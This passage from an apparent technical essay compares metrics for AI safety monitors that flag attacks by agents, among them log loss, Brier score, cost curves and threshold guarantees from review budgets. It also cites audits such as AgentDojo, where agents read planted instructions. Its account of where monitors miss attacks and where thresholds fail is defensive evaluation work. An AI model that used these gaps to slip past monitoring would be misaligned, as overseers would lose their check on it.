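| Log loss | A | 501 | 1 | 291 | 791 |
| Log loss | B, floor of 10⁻⁶ | 401 | 87 | 477 | 791 |
| Brier | A | 96.5 | 0.05 | 3.5 | 99.9 |
| Brier | B | 65.0 | 0.6 | 35.5 | 99.9 |

After recalibration, Monitor B's log loss is 314 and Monitor A's is 500, so B ranks attacks much better by this measure. B's infinite penalty came from poor calibration, which a team could fix by changing 0 to 0.0002. But this fix doesn't catch any of the twenty missed attacks, which still share a score with 99,900 benign actions and account for 170 of the remaining 314.

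The same thing happened when Dimitriadis and colleagues compared four real forecasts of solar flares for 2016 and 2017. The Korean Space Weather Agency's forecast was among the best calibrated by the Brier score, with a calibration term of 0.007 when the best was 0.006, but its calibration term under log loss was infinite. A single event to which a forecast gave a probability of zero is enough to make that term infinite.

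Many papers instead report expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts the scores into bins and averages the gap between the stated and observed frequencies. Dimitriadis and colleagues object that the result depends on an arbitrary choice of bins. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) also prefers the calibration term of a proper score when a model's probabilities control a safety gate. ECE can also hide missed attacks when attacks are rare. Monitor B's ECE looks excellent at 0.0003, even with each score in its own bin, because twenty attacks scored at zero barely change an average over 100,100 actions.

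### Recalibrating a monitor

Observed frequencies can correct a monitor's probabilities only if they come from cases outside the test set. The totals of 314 and 500 are slightly optimistic because they come from recalibrating and scoring on the same actions.

Isotonic regression can also introduce the overconfidence it is meant to correct. If a tester recalibrates Monitor A on a random half of the actions and scores it on the other half, there is a 25% chance that both of A's confident misses fall in the second half. The first half then has no attacks at a score of 0.00002, so the recalibrated probability is 0 and A's log loss on the second half is infinite. Adding one imaginary attack to each group before computing its share of attacks prevents this.

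Platt scaling is less flexible. It usually multiplies a score's log odds by one number and adds another, choosing both to fit the observed outcomes, so it needs less data. *NEXUS* (2026), a system that checks the actions of tool-using agents before they run, recalibrates its risk scores with Platt scaling because its calibration set is small and isotonic regression could overfit. On 128 test cases, Platt scaling had the lowest ECE, while isotonic regression had a slightly lower Brier score. With so few cases, these results are weak evidence about probabilities near 0.001. Like the correction for the attack share, Platt scaling can't change an exact zero unless someone clips it first.

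Better calibration doesn't necessarily improve decisions. *Calibration Is Not Control* (2026) studies when a supervisor should step in during an agent's run, using a text-based simulation of household tasks. Platt scaling cut the calibration error of the agent's confidence score from 0.463 to 0.006. But once the thresholds were reset, the decisions fell short of the best choices by exactly as much as before, because the scaling kept the cases in the same order. Isotonic regression made decisions based on another score worse, because it gave the same value to some cases that previously had different ones.

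Despite these results, recalibration matters to a team that sets its threshold from the stated probabilities or compares them between monitors, because both uses need accurate probabilities.

### A few cases, wrong labels and rare events

The economist Reinhard Selten rejected log loss because it treats giving zero probability to something extremely improbable as "an unforgivable sin", in a passage that Dimitriadis and colleagues quote. He thought small differences between small probabilities did not deserve so much weight. His complaint is fair when the zero comes from rounding, but less convincing when a monitor's near-zero score means a dangerous action runs without any further check.

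Another complaint is that total log loss can depend on very few cases. With probabilities floored at one in a million, the twenty attacks that Monitor B scored at zero are 0.02% of the actions but account for 69% of its log loss. If a team tested A and B on separate sets of 100 attacks, B's lead of 100 points would be about 1.8 times its standard error. After recalibration, B's lead of 186 points would be about five times its standard error, so the uncertainty comes mostly from the extreme penalties.

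Serafini and colleagues recommend putting a confidence interval around the difference between two forecasts' scores and declaring no winner if the interval includes zero. In one of their examples, one forecast gives each of 10,000 places an earthquake probability of 0.001, and the other gives a third of that. Under this rule, with either log loss or the Brier score, the higher forecast wins only if more than twelve earthquakes occur, and the lower one only if fewer than two do. If the higher forecast is exactly right, ten earthquakes will occur on average, and more than twelve will occur only about a fifth of the time. A test with ten attacks would often be just as inconclusive with either score.

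Wrong labels are harder to deal with, because a confidence interval doesn't reveal them. Suppose labelers mark ten harmless actions as attacks, and both monitors gave those actions their lowest score. This adds 108 to Monitor A's total log loss, and it adds 138 to Monitor B's with a floor of one in a million or 207 with a floor of one in a billion. Each monitor's total Brier score rises by only about ten.

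Label errors do suggest a sensible floor for the probabilities, however. If labelers wrongly mark one harmless action in 100,000 as an attack, even a certainly harmless action has a 0.00001 chance of being labeled "attack", so a monitor shouldn't get credit for going lower. With that floor, Monitor B's log loss is 356, well below A's 501. Reading the labeled attacks with the lowest scores will uncover these labeling mistakes as well as confident misses.

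*An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts* (Nikolopoulos, 2025) raises the opposite concern, that proper scores may give rare events too little weight because they cover the whole range of outcomes. The Brier score has this problem in one respect, since it barely distinguishes between low probabilities. The log loss totals show little sign of it, since attacks are 0.1% of the actions but account for 80% of A's loss. Averaging divides both monitors' totals by 100,100, which makes attacks look unimportant but doesn't change how the monitors compare.

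Lerch and colleagues tested whether proper scores that put more weight on extreme outcomes help to identify the better of two forecasts. In their first simulations they generally did not, and ordinary log loss was often much better at detecting the difference. The paper explains this with the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which implies that when one of the two forecasts is exactly right, the most powerful test between them compares their total log losses. Real monitors are never exactly right, so the lemma supports using log loss but doesn't guarantee that it will detect differences between them best.

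Log loss, like AUROC, doesn't account for how many alarms a team can read, which is a more serious limitation for monitoring. Raising an attack's probability from 0.00002 to 0.005 improves Monitor A's total by 5.5 points, even if the team never reads that far down the ranking. Log loss and the Brier score also both average over many cost ratios, including ones that no team would choose.

### The trap in class-balanced log loss

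Log loss becomes an improper score if an evaluator compensates for the rarity of attacks by averaging the loss separately over attacks and benign actions, then giving the two averages equal weight. In the running example, this makes each attack count 1,000 times as much as each benign action.

Lerch and colleagues give the general result. If a tester multiplies a proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome, the best report is no longer the true probability but the true probability adjusted by the weights. With weight w₁ for attacks and w₀ for benign actions, it becomes

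best report = w₁q ÷ [w₁q + w₀(1 − q)]

When w₁ is 1,000 times w₀, an action with a 0.1% chance of being an attack should be reported as 50%, and one with a 5% chance as 98%. Monitor A has a class-balanced log loss of 2.01, and B has 1.66 when its probabilities are floored at one in a million. A monitor that gave every action 0.5 would beat both with 0.69, even though its output contains no information about the action. Its ordinary log loss, though, would total more than 69,000.

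The class-balanced log loss becomes meaningful if the tester first corrects the probabilities to what they would be if attacks made up half the cases. Monitor A's 0.05 then becomes 0.98, and its 0.00002 becomes 0.02. Its class-balanced log loss falls to 0.19, while the constant monitor's is 0.69 because its corrected probabilities are all about 0.5. The corrected probabilities are suitable only for this calculation, since a reviewer who read 0.98 as the chance of an attack in real use would overestimate it about twentyfold.

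The same distortion can arise in training without anyone choosing weights. Ye and colleagues trained their forecaster with a method that compares several attempts at the same question. The standard version of this method divides each reward by the spread of rewards across those attempts. They show that this division can weight some outcomes more than others, which shifts the best report away from the true probability. In their experiments, it made the probability scores worse but hardly affected how often the top-ranked outcome was correct. A team that trained a monitor this way and checked only its accuracy could easily miss the problem.

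## Weighing missed attacks against false alarms

A team that can say how many false alarms are as bad as one missed attack can use that number, the cost ratio M, to compare monitors. It adds up each monitor's errors, counting each missed attack as M false alarms. In the running example, Monitor B has the lower total when M is below 550, and Monitor A has the lower total when M is above 550. Log loss and the Brier score both average these totals over many values of M, but they weight those values very differently.

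### The best threshold for a known cost ratio

Count each false alarm as a cost of 1 and each missed attack as a cost of M. If an action has probability p of being an attack, leaving it alone has an expected cost of pM, and flagging it has an expected cost of 1 − p. Flagging is cheaper when pM is greater than 1 − p, which gives the rule

flag when p > 1/(1 + M)

The threshold is about 1% when M is 100 and about 0.1% when M is 1,000. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) reach the same result in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* by finding where the slope of the total cost is zero. The rule needs calibrated probabilities, which already reflect the attack share, so it doesn't need that share as a separate input.

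This way of counting leaves out the time spent on correct alarms. An older model, which Flores and colleagues trace to a 1922 paper on weather warnings, assigns a cost C to every flag, right or wrong, and a loss L to every miss. The best threshold is then C/L. If a review costs $20 and a missed attack costs $20,000, the threshold is 0.1%. Both models give the same threshold, because catching the attack still costs $20, so a miss costs $19,980 more than a catch, which equals the cost of 999 false alarms.

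At M = 100, Monitor A flags only the actions it scored at 0.05. It raises 1,000 false alarms and misses 40 attacks, for a total loss of 5,000. Monitor B raises 100 false alarms and misses 20 attacks, for a loss of 2,100. At M = 1,000, A also flags the actions it scored at 0.005, so it raises 10,000 false alarms and misses two attacks, for a loss of 12,000. B flags the same actions as before because its other score is zero, which is below every threshold. It still misses 20 attacks, and its loss rises to 20,100. The two losses are equal when 10,000 + 2M = 100 + 20M, at M = 550, and above that A has the lower loss.

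Calibration errors can lead to worse decisions about which actions to flag. Monitor A's score of 0.005 is slightly too high, since only 0.42% of those actions are attacks. A team following the rule would therefore start flagging them at M = 199, although doing so is only worthwhile from M = 237. At worst, this mistake adds a loss equivalent to about 1,400 false alarms.

The calculation also assumes that every false alarm does the same harm, which may not hold if reviewers become careless after a thousand in one day. If reviewers always read a fixed number of alarms, M doesn't affect which monitor is best, because the best one is whichever puts the most attacks among those alarms.

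### Comparing a monitor with no monitor

A cost of 12,000 is hard to judge on its own. Ferrer (2022), in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, recommends dividing it by the cost of the best policy that ignores the monitor. In the running example, flagging nothing costs 100 × M and flagging everything costs 100,000, so flagging nothing has the lower cost when M is below 1,000 and flagging everything has the lower cost when M is above 1,000. A normalized cost above 1 means the team would do better without the monitor.

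| M | Cheaper of all or nothing | Cost of A | Cost of B | Normalized, A | Normalized, B |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 300 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2,100 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| 550 | 55,000 | 11,100 | 11,100 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 12,000 | 20,100 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 30,000 | 200,100 | 0.30 | 2.00 |

At M = 10, Monitor A is useless because none of its scores reaches the threshold of 9%. At M = 10,000, Monitor B is worse than useless, because a team that trusted its scores of zero would miss 20 attacks when it should have inspected every action. Changing those zeros to 0.0002, the observed frequency, would fix this, because the team would then flag everything once M passed about 5,000. As Ferrer points out, a monitor with the right thresholds never has a normalized cost above 1.

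While flagging nothing is the cheaper policy, the normalized cost is

miss rate + FPR × (benign actions per attack ÷ M)

so M and the number of attacks per benign action matter only through their product. Halving the number of attacks has the same effect as halving M.

Expected cost also shows how some familiar metrics weigh missed attacks against false alarms. Accuracy sets M to 1. Balanced accuracy weights each error by the inverse of its class's frequency, which makes M equal to 1,000 in the running example. Ferrer shows that 1 − F1 is the cost at M = 1 divided by the number of attacks plus the number of flags, so if two monitors have the same cost, the one that flags more gets the higher F1, whether or not the extra flags are correct.

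A cost curve plots the normalized cost against M, usually with M on a logarithmic axis. Monitor A's curve stays at 1 until M = 19 and reaches its lowest point at M = 1,000. Monitor B's curve is lower until the two cross at M = 550, and it rises above 1 at about M = 5,000. Readers can find the values of M that apply to their team and see which monitor has the lower normalized cost there.

The right-hand side of such a plot is often based on very few misses. *A comparison of linear and non-linear calibrations for speaker recognition* (2014) tests on about nine million voice comparisons, 0.1% of them true matches, and plots its curves only where there are at least 30 errors of each kind. By that standard, Monitor A's curve should stop at about M = 200, where its misses drop from 40 to two, and Monitor B's 20 misses are too few for any curve. With only two misses among 100 attacks, A's true miss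 rate could be as high as 7%, which would raise its cost at M = 1,000 from 12,000 to about 17,000. B's true miss rate could be as low as about 13%, which would lower its cost to about 13,000. A's advantage at M = 1,000 is therefore likely but not certain.

### Proper scores as averages over cost ratios

Costs are easier to compare across values of M if they are rescaled so that a false alarm costs c and a miss costs 1 − c. Then M = (1 − c)/c, and the best threshold is c. In 1989 the statistician Mark Schervish proved that every proper score is a weighted average of these costs over all values of c. He described scoring rules as "averaging all simple two-decision problems into a single, more complicated, decision problem" (quoted by Flores and colleagues in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*). *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (Reid and Williamson, 2009)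 uses the same weights to connect proper scores with cost curves and ROC curves.

The result is easy to check for one action. Suppose a monitor gives an attack probability p. A team with threshold c misses it whenever c is above p, at a cost of 1 − c. If the action is benign, the team raises a false alarm whenever c is below p, at a cost of c. Adding up these costs with a weight w(c) gives

penalty if attack = ∫ from p to 1 of (1 − c) w(c) dc

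penalty if benign = ∫ from 0 to p of c w(c) dc

With w(c) = 2 for every c, the penalties are (1 − p)² and p², which is the Brier score. With w(c) = 1/[c(1 − c)], they are −ln(p) and −ln(1 − p), which is log loss.

The Brier score therefore weights all values of c equally, which is a strange choice for monitoring. Half of the weight is on values of c above 0.5, where a false alarm is worse than a missed attack. Only 1% is on values where a missed attack is more than 99 times as bad as a false alarm, and 0.1% on values where it is more than 999 times as bad. This explains why Monitor B gets the better Brier score, and why the score hardly changes when the probability assigned to a missed attack drops from 4% to zero.

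Log loss weights the log-odds of c evenly, and therefore also the logarithm of the cost ratio M. Cost ratios from 10 to 100 count as much as those from a billion to ten billion. An attack given a probability of zero incurs an infinite penalty because it goes unflagged at every cost ratio.

Clipping stated probabilities at a floor of ε limits which cost ratios affect the comparison between monitors. A team with a threshold below ε would flag every action whichever monitor it used, so cost ratios above about 1/ε add the same amount to every monitor's loss. With a floor of one in a million, only values of M up to about a million can separate the monitors. Monitors A and B tied at a floor of about 7 in a billion, so A has the lower log loss only if the average includes cost ratios up to about 150 million. Hardly any team would read 150 million harmless actions to avoid one miss. A tester can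 choose a more sensible floor by taking the inverse of the largest plausible M.

Flores and colleagues go further and limit the range of c at both ends. For log loss over a range from a to b, the tester first clips each probability to that range, giving p′, and then uses

penalty if attack = ln(b/p′)

penalty if benign = ln[(1 − a)/(1 − p′)]

(The paper's formula has the opposite sign, and its main statement of the Brier result omits a factor of 2 that appears in the proof.) A perfect monitor gets a penalty of zero. Like log loss with clipped probabilities, the score is proper but not strictly proper.

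| Range of c | Range of M | Total for A | Total for B |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 0.001 to 0.1 | 9 to 999 | 251 | 103 |
| 0.0001 to 0.0015 | about 670 to 10,000 | 19 | 54 |

Monitor B scores better over the first range and Monitor A over the second. Neither result depends on how the tester handles B's zeros, since clipping to the range replaces them. The totals in different rows aren't comparable because the ranges differ in width and in the weight given to false alarms.

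Flores and colleagues show a similar reversal with real patients. Doctors can prescribe tamoxifen to women at high risk of breast cancer, but guidelines disagree about whether the risk threshold should be 1.66%, 2% or 3%. These thresholds treat missing a woman who will develop cancer as between 59 and 32 times as bad as treating one who won't. Among four risk models, one trained with a 2% threshold in mind had the worst ordinary log loss, 0.193 against 0.155 or 0.156 for the others. When log loss was restricted to thresholds from 1.66% to 3%, the same model had the best score, 0.0123 against 0.0153.

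### Hand's criticism of AUROC

AUROC is also an average over cost ratios, but the monitor's own scores determine the weights. The statistician David Hand showed this in 2009. For a calibrated monitor and an attack share q,

AUROC = 1 − (average cost per action) ÷ [2q(1 − q)]

where the average is over values of c drawn at random from the monitor's scores.

In the running example, 90% of Monitor A's scores equal about 0.00002 after recalibration, so 90% of the weight in its AUROC is on M = 45,000. For Monitor B, 99.8% of the weight is on M = 4,995. Their AUROCs, 0.965 and 0.900, therefore measure performance under different assumptions about how bad a missed attack is. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2012), in *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance*, call this "nonsensical", because the relative severity of errors is a property of the problem and can't depend on the classifier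 being tested.

Hand's alternative, the H-measure, uses the same distribution over c for every classifier and assumes the best threshold at each c. On the usual scale, a perfect monitor scores 1 and one no better than a constant scores 0. Hand first suggested the Beta(2,2) distribution, which is centered on equal costs. Equal costs made no sense for some users, whose rarer class made up 2.4% or even 0.032% of cases, so Hand and Anagnostopoulos proposed a new default that peaks at c = q. In their credit card fraud example, with 1,000 legitimate transactions for each fraudulent one, the peak is at M = 1,000.

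The new default distribution is extremely wide, so it suits rare attacks less well than its peak suggests. With an attack share of 0.1%, only about 2% of its weight is on cost ratios above 99. Monitor A gets an H-measure of about 0.05 and Monitor B about 0.45, although A has the lower cost at the peak. Hand and Anagnostopoulos also give a formula for narrower distributions and recommend reporting a second H-measure based on the researcher's own view of the costs, which is the one to use for monitors.

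*Threshold Choice Methods* (Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri, 2011) defends AUROC by rejecting Hand's assumption that users pick the best threshold for each cost ratio. That assumption is optimistic, since a threshold that was best on past data may not be best on new data. Users could instead ignore the scores' values and choose what fraction of cases to flag. If they flag a fraction equal to 1 − c, and all values of c are equally likely, the expected cost falls linearly as AUROC rises, and the weights no longer depend on the classifier.

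One example compares a naive Bayes model with an AUROC of 0.79 and a decision tree with an AUROC of 0.67. When users set the threshold equal to c, the tree has the lower expected loss, 0.231 against 0.328, because the naive Bayes model's probabilities are poorly calibrated. When users instead choose the fraction of cases to flag, the naive Bayes model has the lower expected loss, 0.188 against 0.248. The model with the higher AUROC is therefore better if users don't treat its scores as accurate probabilities.

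This makes AUROC a coherent measure, but the rule behind it is absurd for rare attacks. At M = 100, a team following the rule would flag 99% of all actions. On the paper's scale, its expected loss would be 0.3324 with Monitor A and 0.3325 with Monitor B, compared with 0.001 for flagging nothing. AUROC may still be useful for other purposes, such as comparing monitors whose scores aren't probabilities, but it doesn't reflect how any realistic review team would weigh missed attacks against false alarms.

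*Visualization of Tradeoff in Evaluation* (2015) rejects the H-measure's distribution of costs as arbitrary. Hand and Anagnostopoulos concede that the choice is partly arbitrary, but they fairly point out that AUROC also involves such a choice, which the researcher doesn't get to make.

### Costs in speaker recognition

Speaker recognition systems judge whether two recordings come from the same person. True matches, called targets, are often rare, and the field has scored systems by cost for decades. Its standard measure is the detection cost function:

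cost = miss cost × miss rate × target share + false alarm cost × FPR × (1 − target share)

The target share here is the share the organizers expect in use, which can differ from the share in the test set. *The FFSVC 2020 Evaluation Plan* (2020), for a speaker recognition competition, uses a target share of 1% and treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. Dividing the resulting score by the target share gives the miss rate plus 99 times the FPR. The competition ranks systems by the lowest score they could achieve at any threshold, which doesn't measure whether a developer could have found that threshold in advance.

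The evaluations run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) do penalize badly set thresholds. According to *The distribution of calibrated likelihood-ratios in speaker recognition* (2013), they tested calibration at a single cost setting until 2010. The 2012 evaluation averaged two settings, with thresholds at likelihood ratios of about 100 and 1,000. A likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is if the case is a target than if it isn't. In the running example, these thresholds would correspond to M values of about 10 and 1, so a monitoring team should use the formula with its own settings.

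Other users may have different costs, so Brümmer and du Preez proposed a measure in 2006 that covers many of them, called Cllr (the cost of the log-likelihood ratio). *A Speaker Verification Backend with Robust Performance across Conditions* (2021) describes it as log loss with a chosen weight on each class. In the notation of monitoring, if R is the likelihood ratio that a monitor gives an action,

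Cllr = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1/R) over attacks + average of log₂(1 + R) over benign actions]

This is the class-balanced log loss with corrected probabilities, measured in bits, so a constant monitor scores 1. Monitor A scores 0.27, and Monitor B's zeros make its score infinite. *The VoicePrivacy 2020 Challenge Evaluation Plan* (2022) splits Cllr into a discrimination part, which is the score after the best possible recalibration, and a calibration part, which is the rest. Monitor B's discrimination part is 0.40, still worse than A's 0.27. B has the lower ordinary log loss after recalibration, but it does worse here because Cllr gives most weight to likelihood ratios near 1. With 1,000 benign actions per attack, a likelihood-ratio threshold near 1 corresponds to an M of about 1,000, where A performs better.

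The choice of weights also matters in training. Brümmer and Doddington (2013), in *Likelihood-ratio calibration using prior-weighted proper scoring rules*, fitted simple calibration formulas to a speaker recognizer's scores using several proper scores, then tested them on about 80 million comparisons from the 2012 NIST evaluation. Two scores that put more weight on high thresholds led to lower weighted error than log loss at NIST's two settings. The formula had only two adjustable numbers, so it couldn't be accurate at every threshold, and fitting it with log loss sacrificed some accuracy at high thresholds to improve it at low ones that the evaluation didn't use. Brümmer and Doddington caution that the result may not hold for small calibration sets or other recognizers.

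### Net benefit in medicine

Medical researchers often report net benefit, which expresses the same costs in units of cases caught:

net benefit = (attacks caught − false alarms ÷ M) ÷ number of cases

At M = 100, Monitor A catches 60 attacks and its 1,000 false alarms cancel ten, leaving 50. Monitor B is left with 79. At M = 1,000, A is left with 88 and B with 79.9. Decision curve analysis, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006, plots net benefit against the threshold. Ferrer prefers the normalized cost because a value of 1 immediately shows that a monitor is no better than a constant policy. Net benefit may be easier to explain to people who don't work with metrics, and its plot can include lines for flagging everything and flagging nothing.

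Medicine also has a way to find M, which is to ask how sure someone would need to be before acting. A doctor who operates when the risk of cancer reaches 10% treats one missed cancer as being as bad as nine unnecessary operations. A monitoring team could ask its reviewers how many harmless actions they would be willing to read to find one attack.

Supporters of decision curves have criticized the Brier score for averaging over thresholds that no doctor would use. Flores and colleagues reran the simulation behind this criticism. A highly sensitive test had a much worse Brier score than a highly specific one (0.41 against 0.14) but a better net benefit at a 5% threshold (0.17 against 0.10). When they restricted the Brier score to thresholds from 5% to 20%, the sensitive test also had the better Brier score (0.12 against 0.18). This suggests that the problem is the range of thresholds, not averaging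 itself.

### Attacks of unequal severity

Using a single M assumes that all attacks are equally bad. A natural extension is to give each attack its own weight, so that a monitor's total is its number of false alarms plus the weights of the attacks it missed. The threshold for flagging an action is then 1/(1 + M), where M is now the average weight of a miss when actions like it are attacks. A team would therefore flag a command on a production database at a lower probability than the same command in a test folder.

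Suppose that five of the 100 attacks in the running example are serious and cost 10,000 each if missed, while the other 95 cost 100 each. The average cost of a miss is then 595, just above the crossover at 550. If misses were unrelated to severity, A would cost about 11,200 and B about 12,000. But if A's two misses are both serious and B's 20 are all minor, A costs 30,000 and B only 2,100. If B's misses include all five serious attacks, B costs 51,600. Because missing a few particular attacks affects the total far more here than the overall miss rate does, testers should list the serious misses individually.

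Severity ratings can't go into this sum directly. On Apollo Research's scale from 1 to 10, a catastrophe scores only five times as high as a small slip rated 2, but catching the catastrophe may justify many thousands of times as many false alarms as catching the slip. Someone has to assign a weight to each severity level.

Severity weights can also make a probability score improper, meaning that it no longer rewards honest forecasts. Allen (2023), in *Weighted scoringRules*, describes ways to emphasize important outcomes and warns that some weightings have this flaw. Multiplying a monitor's log loss on each real attack by the attack's severity has the same flaw, as does class-balanced log loss. A safer method weights each action by the harm it could do, judged before anyone knows whether it is an attack, and uses the same weight whether or not it is one. The monitor then still gets its best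 expected score by reporting the true probability. Allen notes that even a proper weighting can change which of two imperfect forecasts scores better, so the weights belong in the test plan.

### When nobody can state the cost ratio

Most teams can't name one value of M, but they can often give a range. If a review costs $20 and a missed attack would cost between $5,000 and $100,000, M is between about 250 and 5,000. At the low end, Monitor A costs as much as 10,500 reviews and Monitor B as much as 5,100. At the high end, Monitor A costs as much as 20,000 reviews and Monitor B as much as 100,100.

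How to combine these depends on what the team will know later. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues distinguish between costs that users will learn before setting a threshold and costs they will never learn. In the first case, or when several teams with different costs will use the same monitor, averaging over the range makes sense because each team can set its own threshold. The range-restricted log loss does this, giving 44 for A and 60 for B. In the second case, the team can set only one threshold, and the expected cost depends only on the average M. If M is uniformly distributed on a logarithmic scale from 250 to 5,000, that average is about 1,600. Monitor A then costs about 13,200 and Monitor B about 31,800.

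Flores and colleagues warn in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* that measuring cost in different units gives the same ranking at any single cost ratio but can give different rankings when costs are averaged over a wide range of ratios. Suppose M is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10 to 10,000. If the unit is one false alarm, A's average cost is about 10,000 and B's is about 29,000. If the unit is one missed attack, A's average is 38 and B's is 21, so the order reverses. The first unit suits a team that has a fixed cost per review but is unsure how much harm an attack would do. The second suits a team that knows the harm but not what its reviewers' time is worth. Range-restricted log loss is close to the second when M is large, because a miss then has a cost of almost exactly 1.

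A report can avoid much of this difficulty by giving the losses at both ends of the range of M and the value of M at which the monitors' ranking changes. A team that is sure its M is above 550 can choose Monitor A without settling on an exact figure. A team whose range includes 550 can compare the possible losses. If M turns out to be 250, choosing A is worse than choosing B by the equivalent of 5,400 false alarms, and if M turns out to be 5,000, choosing B is worse by 80,100.

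## Setting an alarm threshold and checking that it holds

Many teams cannot say how many false alarms one missed attack is worth, but they know how many alarms their reviewers can read. That number limits the FPR, and a team needs only benign cases to choose a threshold that should stay within that limit. It also needs attacks to measure the catch rate. When Gao audited probes in four settings, some probes had low catch rates despite high AUROCs, and some thresholds produced nearly twice as many false alarms as intended.

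### From a review budget to a threshold

Suppose a team's agents take 100,000 actions a week and its reviewers can read 1,000 alarms a week. Attacks are so rare that nearly all the alarms will be false, so the false positive rate can be at most about 1%. If reviewers open whole sessions, the team should count sessions instead of actions, because each step in a session adds another chance of a false alarm.

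The team then scores a sample of benign cases, here called reference cases, and chooses the lowest threshold that keeps false alarms within the limit. It locks the threshold and the monitor's model and prompt, then measures the FPR on new benign cases and the catch rate on new attacks. If the team adjusts the threshold after seeing the results, it needs new data for the next test, because a threshold fitted to one set of cases tends to perform better on that set than on others.

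If the threshold for a 5% limit is set so that five of 100 reference cases exceed it, the true FPR over all benign cases will be above 5% about 62% of the time. The threshold depends on which 100 cases were sampled.

### Why a 5% limit takes at least 59 benign cases

Gao uses a stricter rule based on order statistics, which are the values in a sample sorted by size. In the rule's simplest form, the threshold is the highest score among m reference cases, and the monitor flags only cases that score above it.

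Consider the 5% of all benign cases with the highest scores. The true FPR can exceed 5% only if none of the reference cases came from that group. Each independent reference case has a 95% chance of coming from outside it, so the chance that all m do is 0.95^m. To be 95% confident that the FPR is within the limit, the team needs

0.95^m ≤ 0.05, so m ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4

The formula gives a minimum of 59 cases. With fewer, even the highest benign score in the sample is not a safe enough threshold. The minimum is 29 cases for a 10% limit, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%.

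With more reference cases, the team can lower the threshold to the r-th highest reference score. The true FPR then exceeds a limit α only if fewer than r reference cases came from the top fraction α of benign cases. The chance of this is

∑ from k = 0 to r − 1 of C(m, k) α^k (1 − α)^(m − k)

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k cases out of m. The team picks the largest r that keeps this chance at or below 5%. Tied scores can only make the rule more cautious.

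With 100 reference cases and a 5% limit, r is 2, so only one reference case scores above the threshold. With 372 cases, r is 12, and eleven cases (3%) score above it. More data lets a team get closer to the 5% limit. METR let about six of its 120 benign runs trigger an alarm in its side-task experiments, but this rule would have allowed only one.

Small samples are a particular problem for a monitor with few distinct scores. If a team sets Monitor A's threshold using 100 benign actions, there is a 26% chance that two or more will have the top score of 0.05. The threshold is then 0.05, and the monitor never raises an alarm because no action scores higher. With 1,000 benign actions this practically never happens, and A catches 60% of attacks at an FPR of 1%.

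The guarantee covers only false alarms, so a threshold that meets it may catch every attack or none. It also assumes that the reference cases are independent and come from the same mix of work that the monitor will see in use, so a new tool or kind of task can immediately void it. An overall FPR below 5% can also hide a much higher rate in one kind of work. The 95% confidence applies to a single threshold. If a team set a new threshold every week, two or three a year could have an FPR above the limit.

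### Limits that hold on average

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, compare this kind of guarantee with a weaker one, which keeps the FPR within the limit on average over all the reference samples a team might have drawn. The team chooses the lowest threshold for which

(reference cases flagged + 1) ÷ (reference cases + 1) ≤ limit

With 100 reference cases and a 5% limit on the FPR, the weaker guarantee allows four cases to score above the threshold instead of one. The monitor will catch more attacks, but there is about a 44% chance that the true FPR is above 5%, and a 5% chance that it is above 8.9%. The weaker guarantee seems adequate when a false alarm makes an agent retry a command, but less so when false alarms go to reviewers who have no spare time.

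Schirmer and colleagues tested both kinds of guarantee on monitors that score a language model's output as it appears and raise an alarm at the first step that looks unsafe. They counted false alarms per finished output, which accounts for the added chance of a false alarm at each step. The monitor looked for wrong answers to math problems in one test and for harmful content in others. Both kinds of threshold kept false alarms within their limits. More complex methods, which fit a separate statistical model for each step, sometimes caught more wrong answers but raised their alarms later. The simple thresholds typically flagged a wrong solution about halfway through.

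The quality of the scores mattered more than the choice of guarantee. A classifier trained to spot harmful text word by word caught nearly all of it, while Llama Guard, a general-purpose safety classifier, caught less than 80% of successful attempts to get harmful answers in another dataset. On the math problems, the monitor used scores from a model trained to check each step. When Schirmer and colleagues replaced those scores with the solving model's own confidence in its words, the catch rate at a 30% limit fell from over 90% to about 50%. They tested limits from 5% to 50%, so their results are weak evidence of how the monitors would perform at the limits of 1% or less that rare attacks usually require.

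The same method can limit the miss rate instead, using attacks as reference cases, but it then puts no limit on the FPR. Schirmer and colleagues know of no other monitoring tool for language models that guarantees a limit on the miss rate. With a threshold of 0.005, Monitor A misses two of 100 attacks. This satisfies a 5% limit on average, since (2 + 1)/(100 + 1) is about 3%, but not with 95% confidence, because a monitor with a true miss rate of 5% would miss two or fewer 12% of the time. To miss at most 5% of attacks, Monitor B would have to flag every action, since it gives a fifth of attacks its lowest score.

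### Gao's audit of four settings

Gao used the order-statistic rule to set thresholds for 5% and 10% limits. The settings differ in what the monitor predicts:

- In Models Under Pressure, it predicts whether a user's prompt describes a high-stakes situation.
- In LASR, it predicts whether the model Llama 3.2 3B will refuse a request.
- In AgentDojo, it predicts whether an agent that has just read a planted instruction will carry it out.
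- In ST-WebAgentBench, it predicts whether an agent using business software in a browser will fail at its task.

Only AgentDojo involves attacks in the sense used here. In the other settings, "catch rate" means the share of high-stakes prompts, refusals or failures that the monitor flagged. Gao compared monitors that read the visible text, probes that read activations, and combinations of the two.

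| Setting | Monitor | Reference cases | AUROC | FPR, 5% limit | Catch rate, 5% limit | FPR, 10% limit | Catch rate, 10% limit |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Models Under Pressure | Combined | 69 | 0.957 | 0.7% | 64.2% | 2.3% | 74.2% |
| LASR | Combined | 372 | 0.935 | 2.4% | 71.9% | 9.1% | 78.2% |
| AgentDojo | Probe, last word | 100 | 0.803 | 0% | 5.3% | 18.7% | 52.6% |
| AgentDojo | Combined | 100 | 0.799 | 0% | 2.6% | 20.0% | 57.9% |
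| AgentDojo | Probe, average | 100 | 0.922 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10.5% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | Probe | 23 | 0.874 | none set | none set | none set | none set |

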